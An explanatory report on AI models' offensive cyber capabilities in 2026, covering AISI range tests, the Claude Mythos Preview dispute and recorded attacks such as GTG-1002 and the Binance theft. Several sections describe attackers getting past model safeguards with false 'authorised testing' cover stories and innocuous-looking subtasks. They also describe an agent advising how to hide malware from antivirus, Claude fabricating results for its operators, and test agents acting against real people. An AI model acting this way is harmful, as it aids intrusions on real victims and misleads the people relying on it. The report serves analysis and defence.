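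Kimi K3 was further behind at building exploits. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, ahead of the 24 percent of GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then. The score gives credit for partial progress, and Kimi K3 never got as far as running its own code on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the strongest closed models did so on 20 on average.

Kimi K3 took over the network in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can do so but gives little indication of how reliably. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Moonshot later released the model's weights, according to TechInformed, and nobody can withdraw them now.

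AISI had estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind the frontier earlier that month, before it could test Kimi K3. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on the capture-the-flag exercises and the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges, which put it four to seven months behind. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Kimi K3 roughly fits the four-to-seven-month estimate, since its average score on The Last Ones was just above that of Opus 4.6, which was five months older.

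The lag is the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can run a given capability without safeguards. It is uncertain whether the lag will stay this short. GLM-5.2 caught up with models from before the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and AISI cautioned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match that jump. AISI also considers the comparison on ranges weaker evidence than the comparison on individual exercises, because it has fewer ranges than exercises.

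For an attacker, the practical gap may be smaller than the gap in scores. The testers switched off the safeguards of the American closed models, but the public gets those models with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI put the price of one long attempt on a range at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

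### Zero Energy, a harder range

The Last Ones contained a route that its designers had planted, and following a planted route is arguably closer to solving a puzzle than to attacking a company. AISI therefore built Zero Energy, a simulated company doing sensitive commercial research, with no planted route. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design.

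AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 of its attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

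Luck is a poor explanation for these figures. By the same calculation as before, 12 successes in 12 attempts are consistent only with a true success rate of about 74 percent or more. However, the score covers only one narrow goal, which was to gain administrative control of the computers in the company's research division. The models received that goal but no advice on how to reach it.

Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time to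 pass a test with the time to build one. AISI did not time human attackers on Zero Energy.

The models' methods may matter more than their speed. AISI found that they formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. It defines that level partly as the ability to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI thought its results supported the rating.

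Other tests also show a large but limited advance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges involving real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on challenges Irregular rated easy, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the ratings may not match what AI models find difficult.

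### How far the results carry over to real attacks

The most serious gap is the lack of people defending the network. The Last Ones had none, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. In a real company, an alarm might end the attack, and the NCSC had noted in March that models' attacks tended to be fairly easy to detect. In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. It promised ranges with better defences.

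Zero Energy only partly fulfilled that promise. It had automated protection on its machines but no security team to detect and respond to intruders, so it cannot show whether the models would have escaped detection or kept their access. The testers also had to turn off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. Its size could have made attacks harder, because a small network has fewer ways in, or easier, because it is simpler to find one's way around.

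AISI also misconfigured a router, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. They still had no passwords, but the test resembled an attack by someone who was already partly inside the network. The result is therefore better evidence that the models can spread through a hardened network than that they can get into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

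Some evidence from outside the simulations suggests that the skills the ranges test are useful elsewhere. AISI described how a model found a way for an ordinary user of a real cloud system to reach other users' work and data. The route required five steps, and finding it cost less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The result covers only one system and doesn't show that the model could get past people trying to stop an attack.

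Another objection is that testers measure a model most people cannot use. AISI ran the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled and stated that the results do not reflect public use. The testers reply that they want to know the most a model can do, which refusals would hide. This is reasonable, because safeguards can fail and a thief who stole the model could remove them. But the results describe what could happen if the safeguards failed, and judging the present danger from the public version also requires knowing how often they do. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to trick the model, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests and let about one in twelve through, compared with a refusal rate of 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

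Computing budgets also affect the results. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on each attempt at The Last Ones, 40 times the limit for its long-term comparisons. The cost is small for a criminal who expects a ransom, and a richer attacker might do better, since AISI found that performance was still rising at the limit. Budgets complicate comparisons between models, because a model that performs best with equal tokens may not perform best at equal cost. The Decoder reported that XBOW found an agent based on GPT-5.5, when given more time, often matched or beat Mythos Preview for less money.

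AISI describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better agent software, more money or human guidance could all improve on them. That is right about the models' ability on this network, but they might do worse against a real company, where defenders could stop them. Nobody has measured how far these two effects offset each other. Even without a more realistic test, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) described frontier models' progress as changing "the risk calculus for all organisations".

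The tests also leave out the case that worries many officials most, a person and a model working together. AISI's ranges test models working alone, and AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. A skilled criminal might be able to continue where a model gets stuck, or might already know most of what it could offer. More realistic testing also carries risks. AISI gave agents internet access in some earlier tests, to match the tools an attacker would have, and it paused its riskiest cyber tests after some of those agents acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced tighter controls on internet access in October 2026, and the Astra models had no internet connection when they attacked Zero Energy.

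## Claude Mythos Preview and the dispute over whether it was exaggerated

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in software, including every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations so they could fix their software first. Some well-known security experts thought much of the alarm was marketing.

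People on both sides often treated three claims as one: that the model was a large advance, that it was unique, and that releasing it would have caused a disaster. The first claim is well supported, at least for building exploits. The model was unique only briefly and in part, and nobody has tested whether releasing it would have caused a disaster.

### What Anthropic announced

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic did not explicitly train it to hack, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. If that is right, any company that builds a model good enough at programming will also make it good at hacking, even without intending to.

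Anthropic's staff gave the model a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection, along with a short paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a weakness might be and ran the program to check. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

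The oldest flaw Mythos Preview found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver confirms which pieces have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked where each confirmed range ended but not where it began, so an attacker could give a starting point about two billion places away from the real data. OpenBSD compared positions by subtracting one from the other, and at that distance the result was too large for the space allotted to it and changed sign. The same position therefore counted as both before the gap and after everything confirmed so far. OpenBSD then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed.

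Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could crash it this way. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and got several dozen other findings.

A 17-year-old flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD, was more dangerous because it let a stranger on the internet take full control of any machine that shared files in a certain way. The program had room for 96 bytes of incoming data but accepted up to 400, and the surplus overwrote memory that controls what the machine does next. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote the exploit without human help. The attack was too long for one message, so the model split it across six.

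Carlini and colleagues also compared Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. That figure counts successful attempts, not distinct flaws, and Mozilla had already repaired the flaws in the next version of the browser. In a routine test on about 7,000 entry points to open-source programs, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 did not take full control of any.

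The model had limits that press coverage often left out. After several thousand scans of Linux, it could not break into a machine from outside, though it could turn an ordinary user's account into full control of the machine. The 16-year-old flaw it found in the video software FFmpeg would probably be hard to exploit. It found and combined browser flaws by itself, but Anthropic's staff helped develop some of the results into their most dangerous forms, such as a web page that let an attacker write to the core of a visitor's operating system. But Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for exploits in the evening and had working ones the next morning. This may be the most troubling result for officials worried about misuse, because it suggests that attackers would need much less skill.

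### Project Glasswing

Anthropic said it would not release the model generally until it had safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access and could scan open-source programs as well as their own.

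Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic was to report publicly within 90 days.

Anthropic published its first report early, in a 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). It said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. On 2 June it added about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, to the project. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each new member had to meet security requirements, and many supplied power, water, health care or communications. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

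In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. Seven days later, it released a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), so sceptics could reasonably ask what had changed.

The public did not get the cyber capabilities that Glasswing members had. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed cybersecurity requests to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's Dianne Penn acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that this deliberately conservative approach would also block some legitimate security work. Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but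 it seems to have given up some precision to release the model.

Glasswing members received the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, under the name Mythos 5. In October, Anthropic moved them into the Cyber Verification Program, a broader scheme with three levels of access for security professionals. Restricted access, which began as an emergency measure for about 50 organisations, thus became a standing system for deciding who may use a model to hack.

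### What Mozilla could confirm

The best outside evidence about the model's findings comes from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Its engineers had to fix whatever the model found, and they published a breakdown of their fixes. They fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, according to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

| How Mozilla learned of the bug | Fixed in April 2026 |
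|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | about 37 |
| Other internal methods, such as automated testing | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

The 271 bugs that Mozilla had announced in April make up 64 percent of the month's total of 423. Adding the bugs Mythos found in other releases raises the model's share to about 73 percent. Some commentators wrongly credited it with all 423.

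Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug, but not necessarily that an attacker could use it to take over a computer. Firefox runs web pages in isolated compartments, so an attacker usually needs to combine several flaws, and Mozilla generally does not build exploits to test which bugs would work. Its engineers also saw many attempts in the logs to escape the compartments by a route they had already closed, after earlier bug reports, by redesigning part of the browser.

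The new model's share of the increase is less clear. Mozilla credits both more capable models and much better techniques for directing them. Its engineers had built a system that gave each copy of a model a file to search, required a test to prove each bug, and removed duplicates. They developed the system with Opus 4.6, which had already found what they called an impressive number of previously unknown flaws. Monthly fixes had risen to between 60 and 70 in February and March, before the spike in April. Anthropic points out that Mozilla found over ten times as many bugs with Mythos Preview as it had with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier, but the system had also improved in between, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the model.

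### Most of the findings were secret

More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unrepaired when Anthropic announced them, and details would have helped attackers, so readers had to take most of the claims on trust. Anthropic partly addressed this by publishing hashes, short fingerprints computed from its reports. Changing one word of a report changes its hash, so anyone can later check that Anthropic had written a given report by April, but not that the report is correct.

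For weeks, there was little evidence to check. In April, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, searched the main public catalogue and found 40 entries that might have come from Anthropic's researchers, but only one with a direct link to Glasswing, according to daily.dev's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing CVE count is still guesswork*. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers and knew of 97 patches, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) shared with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches odd and objected that a company asking people to "trust us" was a big problem.

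Outsiders can now check much more. On 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2 percent to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, which had fixed 629 of them. It has published details of many repaired flaws, including one in the encryption library wolfSSL that let attackers forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

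The flaws are therefore mostly real, but the model overrated their severity. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 cases. By late May, reviewers had examined 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical, and confirmed that rating for only 62.4 percent. Maintainers, who know their software best and whom Anthropic does not pay for reviews, gave even lower ratings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings of the same flaws about five months into the project, and found that the model had put 91.5 percent in the top two categories and the maintainers 51.3 percent.

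Garrity also doubted that over 90 percent of the findings were real, because Anthropic had withdrawn more of them than maintainers had fixed. This argument is weaker, since withdrawn and duplicate findings made up 247 of the 2,736 in Anthropic's public ledger, or 9 percent, which is about what you would expect if 91 percent were real. His criticism of the bookkeeping was stronger, because the dashboard listed 421 repaired flaws and the ledger listed 202.

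A reported vulnerability can be a "real" bug without being a security risk, as a recent test on the file-transfer program curl shows. In November, an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities in it. Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five, all of low severity. Another 36 were bugs that did not affect security. The remaining four were not bugs at all, and the suggested fix for one of them would have created the vulnerability it described. Curl had raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability, so the scanner did slightly worse than it would have in spring.

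### Other models could find some of the same flaws

The most cited sceptical study came from AISLE, a startup with its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, on the code from Anthropic's showcase findings. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, spotted the FreeBSD flaw. One small model also worked out the full chain of errors behind the OpenBSD crash.

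However, Fort had done part of the work by choosing the faulty function and explaining where its data came from. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes this objection, and Fort himself wrote that the tests did not show that the models could find and exploit the flaw unaided. A model that can spot a flaw in a function it is given may still be unable to find it in a large codebase.

False alarms widen the gap. After a reader pointed out the problem, Fort gave six models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model reported a vulnerability that was no longer there. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten are faulty. A model that raised a false alarm on one safe function in a hundred would produce about 100 false alarms, and somebody would have to check them all to find the ten real flaws.

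Fort answers that a well-designed system can do the checking, so the system matters more than the model. AISLE's record gives this some support. By April, it had used a range of models to find more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects. *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, a later essay by Fort, describes three further flaws that AISLE found in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished searching it. Mythos Preview therefore missed some flaws, but this doesn't show which system is better, because a second search of any large program may find something new.

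Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reached a similar view after the model was used to scan curl. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the scan found one low-severity vulnerability, and that four other reports were not vulnerabilities. Stenberg called the hype "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that the model was much better than earlier tools. Someone else ran the scan because he never received the access Anthropic had promised him. Many people replied that curl was among the most closely examined programs in the world, as *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) acknowledges.

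That reply explains the low count but also helps the sceptics, because earlier AI tools had also examined curl. The research group Epoch AI reached the same conclusion in June after reviewing all the public evidence it could find. Its report, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found Mythos Preview very capable at discovering flaws, perhaps as good as an elite researcher, but judged that earlier models were already very good. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose steeply in April and May, but Epoch AI cautioned that Glasswing had also brought a surge in spending on the search, so older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

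Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in finding flaws were that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. The claim about false alarms is plausible, because a model that can build an exploit can use it to check that a flaw is real. But the maintainers' later ratings are evidence against the claim about judgement.

### GPT-5.5 and the crisis that did not come

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month, and it scored almost as well as Mythos Preview on some tests. *The Mythos Boomerang* (2026) puts it less than two percentage points behind on AISI's expert-level exercises. GPT-5.5's release did not lead to a catastrophe, so sceptics asked why releasing Mythos Preview would have.

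Epoch AI found two reasons why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked closer in ability than they were. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Glasswing members received. Several of the tests were also too easy, so both models scored near the maximum.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one scale to compare models across tests. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits. Scores had risen roughly linearly since early 2025. In April, Mythos Preview reached the level that the trend predicted for November, which put it about seven months ahead. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

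These estimates are rough. Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals overlap, running from 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and from 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5. But Cheng and colleagues found that Mythos Preview outperformed every other model they compared on the harder exploit benchmarks. It was the only Anthropic model to exploit all 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) in a test using recently attacked ones. In one of its browser exploits, it carried out a plan that Seunghyun Lee, who helped create ExploitBench, had discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex.

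The lack of a crisis after GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence about how dangerous either model's full abilities are, because OpenAI also restricted what the public could do with GPT-5.5. According to Axios, OpenAI vetted security researchers before giving them its more permissive models, much as Anthropic did. The uneventful release is evidence that a model this strong can be released with safeguards without causing immediate disaster, but Anthropic had not claimed otherwise.

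### Anthropic gained from the alarm

Schneier called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* noted that others accused the company of fearmongering. Anthropic did benefit. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying it for access, and describing a product as too powerful to sell is likely to attract customers once it goes on sale.

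Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate, and its severity ratings did turn out too high. That is a good reason to discount its own figures, but not to dismiss results that others produced or checked. Mozilla counted its own fixes, AISI ran its own tests, and academics verified the transcripts from their benchmark, ExploitBench. AISLE also has a commercial interest in the dispute, since it sells a system that competes with Anthropic's and benefits from the idea that the system matters more than the model.

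### How the three claims stand now

The evidence that Mythos Preview was a large advance is strong for developing exploits but mixed for finding flaws. AISI later counted it and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had observed. Newer models overtook it within months, but that does not make the original jump smaller. Stenberg's and Fort's results mostly concern finding flaws, and Epoch AI also thought the size of the advance in that area was uncertain. The evidence is too mixed to support Schneier's flat denial that the model was better than its rivals at finding flaws.

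Some headlines overstated how unusual Mythos Preview was. When pointed at the right code, small models could recognise several of the flaws used to showcase it, and OpenAI had a rival model with related abilities within weeks. In early May, Bailey (2026) wrote in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* that the "Mythos moment" was not about one model. Mythos Preview did stand out for how reliably it turned flaws into complete attacks, but it has since lost that lead. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and by July several closed models could complete the simulated company attack that only Mythos Preview had managed in early April.

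It is still unknown whether an unrestricted release would have caused a disaster, because there was none. Anthropic said the consequences "could be severe". Epoch AI expected that wide access would force companies to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks, which would be serious but not catastrophic. The release of Fable 5 does not settle the question, because Anthropic blocked the disputed abilities.

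The main argument for caution is that software takes time to repair. Mythos wrote an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), whereas patches for serious open-source flaws took two weeks on average and users then had to install them. An attacker with the model in April could therefore have exploited flaws well before many defenders had fixed them. But breaking into a system is only part of a damaging attack, and no one has shown how many criminals would have had the other skills needed or the desire to carry one out.

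Kimi K3, which anyone can run without safeguards, is the nearest thing to a test of whether Mythos Preview would have been safe to publish. It is a weak test, because CAISI and AISI found it far behind the strongest closed models at building exploits. Even if Kimi K3 causes little harm in the first few months after its release, Mythos Preview could still have been dangerous to publish.

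## Recorded attacks, and whether attackers or defenders have gained

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Anthropic's coding agent to break into companies and government agencies. That was almost seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so spies and criminals were already using AI in real attacks well before the tests that alarmed officials most. The amount of harm the AI added is much harder to establish.

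### Capability, use and damage

Capability means what a model can do in a test. Use means that someone has attacked a real target with the model. Damage means the money, data or working systems that the victim then loses.

If a model retrieves the hidden bill in an exercise based on the dental practice, the testers learn that it can exploit that kind of flaw, but not whether any thief has tried. A thief's attempt may fail because the practice has repaired the flaw or notices the intruder. Even if the practice loses its records and pays a ransom, you can't attribute the loss to AI without knowing what the thief could have done without the model.

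Evidence that attackers used AI and evidence of the damage they caused tend to come from different sources. AI companies can read what their users asked a model to do, but they often don't know what the victims lost. Victims and the police can add up the losses, but the traces an intruder leaves seldom show whether a model wrote the code, so a large loss does not prove that anyone used AI.

### Extortion with a coding agent

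Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and demand payment to keep it private. In one month, the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

The criminal gave the agent a file of standing instructions, with a cover story that the work was authorised security testing. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, collected passwords and helped the criminal move through the victims' networks. When antivirus software caught one of the criminal's tools, the agent suggested ways to hide it, such as disguising it as a Microsoft program. It read the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and wrote ransom notes that quoted the victim's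 finances. The demands ran from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

Anthropic reported the ransom demands but gave no figure for what anyone paid. The theft of medical and financial records did harm whether or not a ransom followed. Anthropic concluded that one person with AI could have the impact of a criminal team. Attacks on seventeen organisations in a month make that plausible, but nobody knows how many this person would have attacked without Claude.

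### GTG-1002

The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 is the most cited case of AI misuse in hacking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese group, labeled GTG-1002, that targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

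The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also built software that split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, such as checking whether a password worked. In one sequence, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the work and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes deciding what to take.

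From the speed and pattern of the requests, Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. That figure measures the model's share of the work, not the success of the attacks or the harm they caused. The handful of successes in about 30 attempts does not show whether the model was good at the job, because there is no record of how a human team would have done against the same targets.

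Claude also invented results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it reported, which used up some of the time it saved them. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Most of the group's tools were ordinary open-source programs. Woodward and Rogoyski note that independent analysts considered the coordination and volume of the attacks new. They add that the recorded campaigns exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and conclude that AI does not yet get attackers into systems with sound basic security. That conclusion was reasonable given the 2025 cases, but at least one case from 2026 contradicts it.

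### What Anthropic found in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, criminals, spies and lone activists had all adopted GTG-1002's method, in which a person sets the goal and agents carry out most of the steps.

A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine or military drones. Its agents checked whether security software could detect the group's malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until the software no longer detected it. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also tampered with hotel wi-fi to infect guests' devices, a technique that Microsoft described in July. Microsoft's account supports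 part of Anthropic's, but the evidence of Claude's role comes from Anthropic's own records.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, worked on a larger scale. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. Others took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. An affiliate broke into another software company and extracted the data of about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also copied login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

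In the case that contradicts Woodward and Rogoyski, an AI model helped an attacker get in through something other than a familiar weakness. A French-speaking activist, acting alone, attacked European political parties, news media and think tanks. The activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented WordPress flaw, and it worked on at least four websites. The activist also took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns.

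A group in the Chinese city of Changsha, including two undergraduates, ran agents day and night to look for flaws in security products. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several in its own laboratory and separately tried to break into government systems that used some of the same equipment. Although attackers did the laboratory work, it is evidence of capability rather than harm, because confirming a flaw does not in itself harm anyone.

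Anthropic judged that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. It has an interest in the subject because it sells both the model and the safeguards, though publishing accounts of crimes committed with its own product is also embarrassing. Selection bias is a harder problem, since Anthropic chose the most notable cases and could choose only from the Claude users it had caught.

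An earlier Anthropic analysis covered more users in less depth, examining 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 percent of the accounts, or about 560, had used AI to make malware or other attack tools. This indicates what banned users wanted from the model, but not what share of the world's hackers use AI or how many of the 560 harmed anyone.

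Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos or Fable models. All the cyber cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which were less capable but easier to obtain, and had caused much less alarm. Anthropic's restrictions on the stronger models may have worked, and attackers may also have done well enough with the weaker ones. Anthropic argued that commentators paid too much attention to AI writing exploits, and that the greater risk came from attackers using AI at every stage of an attack, from choosing a victim to sorting the stolen data.

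### The Binance theft

On or around 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion in digital assets from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor. Kim Yo-jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, called the accusation a "grave political provocation".

According to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026), Binance believed the operation had begun as early as June. In September, a fake recruiter held video interviews and sent a test assignment containing malware that the company's security software did not recognise. On 20 October, the attackers used an internal Binance AI tool to get closer to a token, a digital key that let its holder install programs on the company's servers. They later used this access to install the program that set off the theft.

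Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thought Binance's internal AI tool was the only new element in the hack. He said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the attackers had used the tool to help reach two more engineers' computers. The other steps included a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused passwords and an overly broad permission, and Segal said "none of it required a model". His company sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial reason to stress fake interviews, but his description broadly matches what Binance published.

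*North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which experts thought North Korean hackers might be using AI models to research targets, find weaknesses and deceive employees. They pointed to the growing complexity and precision of such attacks. The headline states the use of AI as fact, but the article notes that nobody has confirmed it. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic had found in 2025 that North Korean workers depended on Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies. However, precision is poor evidence of AI, since patient human attackers can also be precise.

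Segal and the other experts could both be right, since he said that the attack did not require a model and they said that the attackers may have used one. If the attackers did use a model, it might have saved them weeks of work or made no difference to the outcome.

The part Binance has confirmed is closer to what specialists call "AI security", because the attackers used the company's own internal tool against it. Tighter limits on what the tool could access might have prevented that, but vetting the customers of Anthropic or OpenAI probably would not have.

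### Losses rose, but AI may not be the reason

The Binance theft also shows why totals are a poor guide to AI's effect. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, told Bloomberg that North Korea had stolen roughly as much in one evening as in the previous six years combined. Its total for 2026 will therefore be far higher than in earlier years, and AI models also became much better at hacking that year. But most of the increase comes from a single attack, and it is unconfirmed whether the thieves used AI.

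Earlier figures have the same weakness. Constantin cites a TRM Labs estimate that groups linked to North Korea accounted for about 76 percent of losses from cryptocurrency hacks in the first four months of 2026. Much of that came from two attacks in April, so one more or one fewer big theft could have changed the percentage a good deal. The estimate also doesn't show whether the attackers used AI.

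The size of a loss depends on what people count. Binance said it had replenished 98 percent of the affected token assets by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Replenishing assets does not recover the stolen ones, so somebody still has to bear the cost.

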